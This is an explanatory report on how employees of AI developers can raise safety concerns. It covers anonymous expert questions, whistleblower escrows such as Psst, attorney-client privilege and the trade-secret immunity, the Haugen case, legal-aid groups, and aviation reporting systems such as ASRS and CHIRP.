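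An employee's own laptop may be the weakest point, because if her employer's software records what happens on it, the software can capture her question before Tor encrypts it. AIWI therefore tells people not to use work devices, or personal devices they have also used for work.

### Six suspects

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 40 of them work on a project, and six of those 40 have seen a particular test result. One of the six asks Third Opinion about the result and describes it precisely. Tor and GlobaLeaks work perfectly, but one of the experts breaches the terms by mentioning the question to a friend, and the company learns of it.

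A manager who knew only that an employee had talked would have 2,000 suspects. That number would fall to 40 if the question revealed the project, and to six if it revealed the result, giving each of the six about a 17% chance of being the source. The manager may narrow this down further without breaking any encryption. Company records might show that only three of the six opened the file that month, and perhaps one of those three had objected to the result in a meeting. AIWI's security guide warns of this danger with the phrase "facts are their signature".

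The remedy is to ask a question that more people could have asked. If five developers run the same kind of test and each has 40 people on the project, a question about that kind of test could have come from any of 200 people. To widen the pool of possible askers from six people to 200, the employee has to leave out what was unusual about the result.

Writing style can also identify someone, especially when there are only six people to compare. AIWI suggests rewording the question with an open-source language model running on the insider's own computer. Using a commercial chatbot would be a mistake, since an OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT for help would be sending the draft to OpenAI. Whistleblower-Netzwerk reports that AIWI has also built an early version of a tool for disguising writing style.

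### Proving employment without giving a name

When a sender is anonymous, the recipient cannot tell an employee from a rival, a prankster or a journalist. Third Opinion doesn't check whether senders are employees, and it has little need to when their questions are general. An impostor could waste an expert's time, or a company could pose as an insider to find out which experts help AIWI, though by default it would not learn their names. A recipient that meant to confront a company or alert a regulator would need better evidence that the sender worked there. The obvious check is to ask for a message from a work email address, but that would reveal the sender's name and might leave a copy with the employer.

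An anonymous credential would let an employee prove that she works at the company without revealing which employee she is. One way to make one is with a blind signature, which requires an issuer who already knows who the employees are, such as the company. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N.

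1. The employee picks a random serial number and turns it into a number m with a public formula. She also picks a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ.
2. The issuer confirms that she is an employee, raises what she sent to the power d, and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. She divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, the issuer's signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
4. Later she sends the serial number and the signature to the recipient over Tor. The recipient raises the signature to the power e. If the result is m, the issuer must have signed it.

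Because r is random, the number the issuer saw could belong to any serial number. Even if the recipient later showed the credential to the company, the company could not work out which employee had obtained it.

The company could still undermine the scheme by giving credentials only to people who asked, which would give it a list of suspects, or by using a separate key for each person, which would reveal who had signed up. To prevent this, it would have to issue credentials routinely to all 2,000 employees and use the same key for everyone. The 2024 letter asked companies to help set up an anonymous process, and issuing credentials would be a concrete way to do that.

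Ring signatures would work without the company's help. Many engineers already publish a cryptographic key, for instance to sign their code. An engineer can use her private key and her colleagues' public keys to produce a signature that proves someone in the group signed, without revealing who. The recipient would have to verify that the keys belong to employees.

A credential also doesn't stop the content of a message from identifying its sender. If the employee in the example proved that she was one of the 2,000 and then described the test result, there would still be six suspects. A credential that only the 40 people on the project hold would give the recipient more reason to believe her, but she would lose some anonymity even before describing the result.

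### When a safe question is too vague

AIWI asks people to be as specific as they safely can, because a very general question may get a generic answer or none. In its example, Tom, an employee at the fictional Omega AI Labs, is worried that his company does not publish its test results. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him ask instead what a developer should consider when deciding whether to publish, when it should or should not do so, and what leading developers have done publicly. The experts can then give Tom a rule, which he can apply to his company without telling them the facts of his case.

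The engineer could do the same. An expert might answer that skipping a hacking test is tolerable if the new model is barely better at programming than the last one and another team has run a similar test, but serious if the company promised the test in its safety policy. She can compare each condition with what she knows. If the answer prompts her to look for a similar test by another team, she may even be able to settle the matter inside the company.

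The method should work well for questions about contracts and ordinary industry practice. One of AIWI's sample questions is what kind of non-disparagement agreement would be unusual or possibly illegal, especially in an exit agreement that affects vested equity. An employee leaving OpenAI in early 2024 could have asked this, and an employment lawyer could have answered without knowing the company.

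Third Opinion is less suited to a new kind of danger. Labenz was worried because GPT-4 was a huge advance on earlier models while the safety measures had hardly improved. He could have asked in general terms how many testers a developer should use, but the size of the advance was secret, and an expert who had never seen the model could not have judged it from a vague description. The employee who saw the test result has the same problem if the model did something that nobody has described in public. If the employee described it clearly enough for an expert to assess, the company might also recognize the description. Third Opinion's experts answer from public information, so they are likely to know least about discoveries that only insiders can make.

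An answer after three weeks can help someone worried about an ongoing company practice, but it would come too late for an engineer whose company plans to release a model on Friday. AIWI says it can try to answer faster when a case is urgent.

If an expert has to see the evidence, AIWI proposes including the expert in the insider's conversations with a lawyer, where the law allows it. The expert can then look at the details that the first question left out, but the insider has to trust one more person with the secret.

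## Psst: holding reports until other employees come forward

Psst is a nonprofit that stores reports from technology and government workers and looks for matches among them. An employee who doesn't want to be the only one to speak can leave an encrypted report in its "digital safe" and ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing with it unless a colleague raises a similar concern. The safe is an information escrow, which keeps a report sealed until a condition set by its author is met. Psst asks for a detailed description, unlike Third Opinion, which asks people to leave out anything confidential.

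Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024. Gibson, a human rights lawyer, had run the whistleblower protection program at The Signals Network, where Petras headed operations. Scorah had led Lioness, another group that supports whistleblowers. According to CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Gibson had watched three people at Meta each hold one piece of a story about how the company moderated posts during the war in Gaza. Two of them were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out. Psst opened the Safe on January 20, 2025, with seed money from a Silicon Valley charity and from donors it declined to name.

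### Why each witness waits for another

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) explains how several people can know about the same wrongdoing and all stay silent. Its main example is a professor who harasses students. A student who complains alone risks retaliation, and it is her word against his. Her claim would be easier to believe if others came forward later, but she can't know whether they will, or whether there are any others. She may also doubt that what happened to her was serious enough to report, and would be surer if she knew others had objected to the same behavior.

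Each student may therefore be willing to complain second but not first. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that crowd at the edge of the ice because a killer whale might eat the first one to dive in. The engineer who knows about the skipped test has the same two reasons to wait, since she could lose her job and she isn't sure how much the test matters. Mark MacGann, who gave journalists more than 100,000 internal records from Uber and now sits on Psst's board, waited many months for colleagues to step forward first, according to GIJN.

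In the escrow that Ayres and Unkovic propose, an intermediary passes complaints to the authorities only when at least two people have accused the same professor. A student who uses the escrow knows she will never be the only accuser. She doesn't know whether anyone else has filed a complaint, so if two accounts agree on the details, the professor can't easily dismiss one as a copy of the other.

Ayres and Unkovic also simulated a university where each harassing professor has between one and four victims. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain alone without an escrow, that 5% of those would switch to the escrow once it existed, and that 15% of the silent victims would start using it. A harassing professor's chance of facing an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. About 74% of deposits never found a match. Professors with only one victim became slightly less likely to be investigated,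 because a deposit against them could never be matched. When they assumed instead that 70% of victims would complain alone, the escrow reduced the number of investigations. Ayres and Unkovic chose their starting numbers by informally asking professors and students, so the results illustrate the mechanism and do not predict a real escrow's effects.

### What happens to a deposit

The insider opens the Safe in a browser, on a device that has no connection to her employer. Psst recommends Tor Browser for greater anonymity. She writes down what she knows and chooses between sending it to a lawyer immediately and keeping it sealed until a match appears. Psst has also described a third option, a dated private record that nobody else reads, though its *Safe* page mentions only the first two.

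An employee who decides to wait can label her deposit with the name of the organization, the department and the type of concern. Psst's legal team compares these labels by hand. When the labels on two deposits match, a lawyer decrypts both to check that their contents match too, then contacts each author separately. Neither author learns who the other is or what the other wrote, and TIME reports that both must consent before Psst connects them. The employee can withhold her name from Psst too, but she has to leave a way to reach her, such as an account on the messaging app Signal.

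Psst's lawyers advise an employee on her options for free, and Psst says that legal privilege covers deposits from people who come for legal advice. If she needs to sue, Psst can refer her to outside lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). Two matched employees can take their information to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress, or decide to do nothing.

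Ayres and Unkovic would remove that last choice and have the escrow forward matched complaints automatically, so that each depositor can count on the other and nobody makes a deposit just to find out who else has complained. Psst lets each person decide after the match, which is easier on someone whose job or visa is at stake but leaves the other person alone again if one of the two withdraws.

Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe. Gibson told GIJN that the system had found at least one match, but could not give details. Most people asked to speak to a lawyer right away, so in practice Psst has worked mainly as a legal-aid group.

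Psst's best-known cases don't show whether matching works, and Psst does not attribute any of the cases it lists to a match in the Safe. It found an employment lawyer for Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp who sued Meta, alleging that it ignored serious security flaws. It also represented a group of former Microsoft employees who revealed that the company was selling AI to oil producers while promoting AI as a way to cut emissions. That group had formed before the Safe opened. Gibson did see an advantage in there being several Microsoft employees, because the company could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information.

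### Callisto, the model for the Safe

Psst loosely modeled the Safe on Callisto, a nonprofit's online system for reporting sexual assault at American colleges. A student writes a record of what happened and can then send it to the college, enter it into a matching escrow or keep it. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version for use beyond colleges. Its users enter something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number. Only a lawyer working for Callisto can decrypt an entry, and only after a second user has identified the same person.

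Callisto reported in 2018 that 10,506 people had visited its campus sites since launch, or 9.1% of the undergraduates with access. Users entered 30.1% of completed records into the escrow and reported 13.7% to their college. In WGBH's *A Tech-Based Tool to Address Campus Sexual Assault* (2017), Callisto's founder, Jess Ladd, said that reports of sexual assault had doubled at colleges with the system. Colleges that adopt Callisto may also encourage reports in other ways, so the system may not account for the whole increase.

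Matches seem rare. *Callisto*, an article on a law firm's website, states that about one in 40 people who chose matching found another victim of the same perpetrator. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, about one in four did.

An escrow may work less well for AI developers than for colleges. A college escrow can match reports of assault by the accused person's phone number, which belongs to only one person, while "safety testing" at a large company could refer to dozens of separate problems. The number of people who could make a matching report can also grow over time at a college, because a person who commits assault may go on to harm others. If five employees know that an AI developer skipped a safety test, they may be the only people who ever find out.

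### The chance of a second report

Suppose that n people know about a problem and each independently makes a deposit with probability 0.2. The chance that nobody does is 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one person does is n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. A match is possible in every other case, so its probability is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ − n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

Someone who has already made a deposit has better odds, because she needs only one of the other n − 1 people to make one too. Her chance of a match is 1 − 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

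| People who know | Chance of at least two deposits | Chance of a match for someone who has made a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 62% | 87% |
| 40 | over 99% | over 99% |

The 20% is an assumption, and probably a generous one, given that the Safe received 55 deposits in a year from the whole technology industry and the government. If each person's probability were 5%, ten witnesses would make at least two deposits only 9% of the time. Colleagues also influence one another. In the extreme case where either everyone makes a deposit or nobody does, the chance of a match is 20% for a group of any size, which is higher than the table's figure for three people and much lower than its figure for ten.

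An escrow is therefore best suited to problems that many employees can see, such as an exit agreement that everyone has to sign or a general weakening of safety tests. It works poorly when only a small team knows about a danger, such as an alarming result from an unreleased model. If only one person has seen the result, there can never be a match. If three people have seen it and two come forward, the company will easily guess who they were. Gibson told GIJN that technology companies have responded to earlier leaks by restricting access to information, so each insider tends to know less. That gives insiders more reason to combine what they know, but it also leaves fewer people who know the same thing.

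Psst could match more reports if it accepted ones that are only loosely related. Ayres and Unkovic consider a similar case, a mathematics department in which seven students each accuse a different professor. Together, the complaints might show that the department has a problem without proving any one accusation. In the same way, reports of a skipped test and an ignored security warning at one AI developer might together suggest that managers are cutting corners, but neither report would make the other more credible.

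Waiting for a match could also delay or prevent a report that the engineer might have made alone. With five witnesses, the escrow produces a match 26% of the time. If each witness instead had a 6% chance of going to a lawyer or regulator alone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 27%. An escrow is useful for people who would otherwise say nothing, but anyone prepared to speak to a lawyer now has little reason to wait.

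### Delay, break-ins and false matches

While a report stays sealed, nobody can act on it. If one engineer describes the skipped test in March and a colleague does so in September, the company may have been selling the model for six months before a lawyer reads either account. Psst lets depositors ask for a lawyer at any time, aims to respond within three business days, and gives a Signal number for urgent cases. But the engineer has to notice that the danger has grown, and she may have moved to another project or left the company. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that an escrow should alert depositors when the legal deadline for a claim approaches. Psst could send similar reminders to people who left contact details, asking whether they still want to wait.

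The Safe also puts many people's secrets in one place. TIME points out that a lawyer has the decryption key, that an opponent could sue Psst to get it, and that a website is somewhat easier to attack than an app like Signal. Privilege may keep deposits out of court, but it won't stop a hacker or a government that ignores the law. Gibson acknowledges these weaknesses and argues that the status quo is riskier, because it relies on the few people willing to destroy their careers.

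Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab have built a prototype that would prevent even Psst from reading a deposit early. Trapp describes how it works in *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The insider's device encrypts the report so that only Psst's private key can open it, then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations. When enough matching reports have arrived, the servers release their fragments, and Psst can rebuild each report from a set number of them, say three out of five.

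In a simple version of the mathematics, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. One point on the line reveals nothing about that height, but any two points are enough to calculate it. With this design, a thief would have to break into several servers and also steal Psst's key. To obtain an unmatched report, a court would need to compel several organizations to cooperate, and they might be in different countries. But Psst describes automatic matching as a feature of future versions of the Safe. Until then, depositors have to trust Psst's lawyers not to look at their reports.

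Automatic matching could pair unrelated reports. In the design described in Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, two reports match if they have the same company and issue label, such as "AI safety". At an AI developer, a report of a skipped hacking test could therefore match a complaint about a chatbot's advice to teenagers. When Psst's lawyers match reports by hand, they can spot such a mistake before they contact anyone, but by then they have read both reports.

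A company could also submit a fake report to find out whether a real one exists. To discourage this, Ayres and Unkovic would let the escrow reject deposits that seem to be in bad faith and would bar withdrawals for a year or two. According to the Whistleblowing International Network, Psst vets deposits for authenticity. The Harvard lab has also built ways for people to prove anonymously where they work. In one, the software makes up a grocery list, which the employee emails from her work account to her personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, which proves that the sender has a work address, and the email looks harmless to anyone at the company who sees it.

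This would keep out strangers, but the company's security staff have work addresses too. Psst would not tell them who wrote the matching report or what was in it. But if a lawyer got in touch about a match, the company would learn that somebody had reported the problem and could start looking for the source.

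## Lawyers and legal-aid groups as the first recipient

Most people who contact Psst ask to speak to a lawyer right away. They have good reason to under American law, because a lawyer is the only recipient outside government who offers an insider two protections. A court normally cannot force a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence, and federal law lets an employee show a lawyer a trade secret in order to report a suspected violation of law.

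### Attorney-client privilege

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal judge Jed Rakoff set out the usual test for attorney-client privilege. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice. Courts apply the test narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence from them.

Privilege can begin before a lawyer takes the case. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers free legal help, treats even a first message as privileged, but it represents only people who have signed a paper agreement and proved their identity. The engineer who knows about the skipped test could therefore start anonymously, but she would have to give her name to become a client. Her report would then no longer be anonymous, but her lawyer would have a legal duty to keep it confidential.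 According to The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers*, privilege covers clients who seek legal advice, and everything else gets ordinary confidentiality, which a court can override.

A client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling someone else what he and his lawyer discussed. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defense and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with third parties, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If he typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he gave up privilege over that information.

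Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not help, because an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it. The same is true of the message that gave the release date as the reason for skipping the test. The engineer's discussion of it with her lawyer is privileged, but the message itself is still ordinary evidence.

Halgand-Mishra (2026), in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, reports that several people approached The Signals Network, which she directs, because ChatGPT had recommended it. She worries about how much they told the chatbot first, since an employer could demand those conversations in a lawsuit.

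### The immunity for trade secrets

Privilege protects the conversation, but a company could still accuse the engineer of giving away a trade secret. Congress addressed this in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets two conditions:

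- She makes it in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official.
- She makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. Before 2016, the corresponding exception mentioned only reports to government bodies, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Employers must now tell employees about the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer them to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the uninformed employee.

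The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so its wording does not rule out a claim that an employee broke her confidentiality agreement, and it does not excuse unlawful access to the material. Theft of a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. People who report a danger seldom intend that, so a civil lawsuit is probably the greater threat.

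Suppose the engineer has a two-page memo that explains how the hacking test works and records that her colleagues skipped it. The company's published safety framework requires the test, so she suspects a breach of SB 53. She sends the memo to a lawyer and asks whether to report the company to the state. Her message is privileged, and the immunity covers the trade secrets in the memo.

She could instead send the memo, for the same reason, to a nonprofit staffed by AI researchers. They might understand it better, but they are neither attorneys nor officials. If the nonprofit had agreed to pass the memo on to an official, she could argue that she was reaching one "indirectly", but a court might not accept that reading. Her messages would not be privileged either, and the company could ask a court to make the nonprofit hand them over. AIWI reports that OpenAI has already subpoenaed nonprofits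 that criticized it.

Now suppose the framework never mentioned the test and no other law required it. The engineer still thinks the release was dangerous, and her request for legal advice is still privileged. But she has no violation to report, so the immunity may not cover the memo even though she sent it to a lawyer. She could say she wanted the lawyer to find out whether the company had broken a law, but "suspected" implies that she already had some reason to think so. It would be safer for her to describe the problem first without explaining how the test works, and let the lawyer decide whether the memo is needed.

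New technology often creates such cases. LawAI gives the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Nobody knew at first whether it was legal, and by the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen's lawyers dealt with a similar problem in 2021. Haugen had worked on election misinformation as a product manager at Facebook (now Meta) until that spring. She had gathered tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

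A mutual colleague suggested that Haugen call Whistleblower Aid. Its founder, John Tye, had reported concerns about government surveillance through official channels in 2014 and spent about $13,000 on lawyers. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), Tye recalls that he first advised her to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she didn't want to become the company's adversary. Tye told her that federal anti-retaliation laws would protect her if she filed, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act.

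Much of what worried Haugen, such as an algorithm that spreads angry posts, was not clearly illegal. But a company may break the law by misleading its investors about what such an algorithm does. The complaints therefore alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" in Facebook's statements to investors (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). This framing made the documents evidence of a suspected violation, which the trade secret immunity also requires.

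Frances Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, according to GBH's *Facebook's new whistleblower is renewing scrutiny of the social media giant* (2021). Haugen also gave documents to Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal. GIJN quotes her as saying she "auditioned" him and found him less sensationalistic than the alternatives. By September 18, Facebook was publicly disputing the Journal's articles. AIWI's *Frances Haugen* dates her disclosures to the SEC, Congress and the Journal to September and October. But the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the ‘Facebook Papers’?* (2021) says the SEC filings were spread over several months, so they may have begun before the Journal published anything.

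Whistleblower Aid built a team to remove the names of Facebook users and junior employees from the SEC filings, and Congress received the redacted copies. Haugen had wanted anonymity, but Tye told her she could not stay anonymous and also speak publicly about policy. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified in the Senate two days later. On October 25, a group of 17 American news organizations began publishing stories based on the redacted copies. ABC News got its copy from a congressional staffer, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

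The law protected Haugen better with some recipients than with others. Tye said that federal law barred Facebook from blocking her communications with the SEC or Congress, and that her confidentiality agreement acknowledged this. Facebook told the Senate it would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress, but made no such promise about regulators or the press. Lawyers quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Greg Keating Quoted in The Facebook Whistleblower, Frances Haugen* thought talking to journalists was riskier for her, and were unsure how far the protections applied to someone who had already resigned. The trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

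A Facebook spokesperson called the documents stolen, but the company never sued her. AIWI notes that some observers thought a lawsuit would have made the backlash worse. Public sympathy may therefore have protected her where legal protection was weak, and an insider with a more technical complaint might get less sympathy.

By October 2021, Whistleblower Aid had spent more than $250,000 on lawyers, security, media coaching, travel and equipment for Haugen's case. It had to keep the case secret, so it could not ask the public for money until she came forward.

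An employee of a private AI company might find it harder to use the same method, because private companies usually publish less for investors than Facebook did. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* describes a July 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts with employees, which shows that whistleblowers can report a private company to the SEC. But a complaint about a dangerous model may be harder to turn into an SEC case.

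### Who represents AI insiders

AIWI refers insiders to several organizations that offer free or cheap legal help. Besides Psst, they include Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network, the Government Accountability Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The table draws mainly on AIWI's profiles of these last four: *Whistleblower Aid*, *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, *Government Accountability Project* and *LASST*.

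| | Whom it helps | Suspected violation needed | Anonymous first contact | Cost to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | Workers in technology, government and national security, mainly in the United States | Yes | Yes | Free, apart from a small share of any SEC award |
| The Signals Network | Whistleblowers in many industries, worldwide | No | Yes | Free |
| Government Accountability Project | Corporate and government whistleblowers in the United States | Yes | No | Greatly reduced rates, sometimes free |
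| LASST | AI insiders with legal problems in the United States, and people who support them | Not stated | Yes | Free advice, and grants for other lawyers |

Whistleblower Aid has the most relevant experience, since about half its cases involve technology. It accepts cases where the violation is unclear, as long as someone suspects one. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years but has little background in AI. AIWI doesn't list California among the places where either group's lawyers are licensed, so the engineer might also need a local lawyer for a claim under state law.

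If the engineer did not suspect a violation, she could try The Signals Network, which helps people who disclose any threat to the public interest that they learn of through work. It can pay for lawyers, living expenses, temporary relocation and counseling, and decides on applications within a day or two. But the number of people contacting it rose 268% in 2025, and it acknowledged in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that it could not help all of the 220 people who had asked so far that year.

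LASST is the only one of the four that specializes in AI safety. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. Its AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund can pay for advice before a disclosure, defense against retaliation, responses to subpoenas and technical consultants. Applicants who are themselves whistleblowers do not have to show financial need. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked the fund as inactive in April 2026, but AIWI's page on legal funds, last changed in November 2025, presents it as open. An insider would need to ask LASST whether the fund is still open.

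LASST also campaigns against some of the companies whose employees it might represent. According to its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, it helped organize opposition to OpenAI's corporate restructuring. An OpenAI insider may like having a lawyer who already knows the company, but OpenAI could use the connection to portray her as part of a campaign.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented Haugen, offered free help to former OpenAI employees after Vox reported on their exit agreements. Kokotajlo accepted and recommended him to others, and by June 2024 Lessig had 15 clients, according to Gazetteer SF. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, so OpenAI could not withhold them to make someone sign a non-disparagement agreement. His clients still worried about being sued if they spoke out. In April 2025 he asked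 a court to hear 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Lessig helped people who already agreed with one another and had left the company. A current employee of a developer could not assume he would have time to help.

### Who pays

AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* puts the usual legal bill in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000. Some lawyers charge nothing at first and take a share of any money the government recovers. This works for fraud cases, where there is often money to recover, but there may be none in a case about a skipped safety test.

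The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It awarded only $60 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The SEC recently refused an award to someone who had tipped off the media first (Rastello, *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, 2026). An insider who hopes to pay a lawyer from an award therefore has a financial reason to go to the SEC before the press.

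Most AI safety cases will probably depend on donors. LASST received $150,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*. Whistleblower Aid spent more than that on Haugen alone.

### What a lawyer cannot do

A lawyer works for the client, not the public. Whistleblower Aid promises in *Our Services* that if a client decides not to go ahead, it will never publicize what she said. That promise makes it easier for people to ask for advice. It also means that if the engineer's lawyer advises her to keep quiet to protect her job and visa, and she agrees, nobody outside the company will learn about the test.

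Her lawyer may also not understand why the test matters. An expert from Third Opinion or a consultant paid by LASST's fund could explain it, but the lawyer should be the one to bring that person in. Rakoff noted that privilege can extend to a skilled professional acting as a lawyer's agent, whereas an engineer who called the same expert herself might lose the privilege on whatever she repeated.

Even with an expert's help, the lawyer has only the evidence the client can lawfully provide. LASST and The Signals Network both refuse to support unlawful conduct, so the engineer cannot strengthen her case by searching folders she has no right to open. If the company replies that another team ran an equivalent test, her lawyer can ask to see the results, but the company can refuse unless there is already a lawsuit.

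## Safety hotlines and ombudsmen: the aviation model and proposals for AI

A lawyer can keep an engineer's report of a missing test confidential but may not be able to tell her whether the test matters. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has served American aviation since 1976, can do both. It takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others, and its staff have long experience in aviation. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an example in their advice to California, and several proposals for AI are based partly on it.

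### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call while approaching an airport near Washington. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. That December, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain while approaching the same airport, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting program in May 1975. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, and it recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the program, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Although ASRS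 is independent of the regulator, it is still run by a government body.

### From a report to an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

1. A pilot sends in a form online or by mail. The top part, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it.
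3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the pilot with questions.
4. The staff remove everything that identifies the pilot and return the strip, which serves as proof of filing.
5. After a final check, the report enters a public database, and the staff destroy the original.

These reports are confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who sent each one until it returns the identification strip. NASA says the program has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. According to AOPA, people in aviation were skeptical of the program at first.

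ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem. In 2023 it sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Between April 1976 and December 2023, the program received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. The staff also study groups of reports for patterns, such as factors that contribute to incidents in which aircraft fly into the turbulent air behind other planes.

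NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 per working day. In its first days, it received about 400 a month. The staff has not always kept pace. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. At that time, about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

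### What the pilot gets in return

A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a pilot's mistake in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

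- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline can still punish the pilot. A separate law, AIR21, forbids retaliation against people who raise air safety concerns with their employer or the federal government. Wilson and colleagues report that after the death of Joshua Dean, a Boeing whistleblower, ten more Boeing employees made their concerns public. Each had seen hazards without knowing about the others. By then ASRS was almost fifty years old, which suggests that a good system for reporting mistakes in the cockpit may do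 little for people whose complaint is about their employer.

### CHIRP, a charity that does the same work

Britain's equivalent is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP). According to CHIRP, it began as a research project in Farnborough, published its first bulletin in December 1982 and became a charitable trust in 1996. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), recommends it to aviation employees who feel unable to report a concern to their employer or to the regulator. Like ASRS, it takes confidential reports but not anonymous ones (CAA's *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme*). If the person reporting agrees, CHIRP raises the matter with the organizations involved (CHIRP's *Improving safety in the air and at sea*).

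The CAA has funded the aviation program since it began, but a board of trustees governs the charity, and CHIRP says donors have no part in its decisions. An independent recipient of reports can therefore operate for decades on a regulator's money, though it can also lose that funding. The government stopped funding CHIRP's maritime program in 2011 after a general spending review, and a later minister refused to restore it. The program had to turn to charities such as Trinity House, according to OnboardOnline's *UK Maritime Minister Snubs Safety Funding Request*.

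Both systems benefit from the fact that many people in aviation make the same small mistakes. If ten pilots misread the same taxiway sign, the cause is probably the sign rather than fatigue. American pilots also have a personal incentive to report, because doing so can save them from a fine or suspension. Analysts who have flown the same kind of aircraft can tell an ordinary slip from a sign of something worse.

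### Proposals for AI

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, proposed a hotline for AI employees in *Why we need an AI safety hotline*, which MIT Technology Review published in September 2024. It would let employees who were worried but unsure talk to an expert without making a formal accusation. Third Opinion, which opened three months later, is the closest existing service, but it works mainly through written questions and can take weeks to answer.

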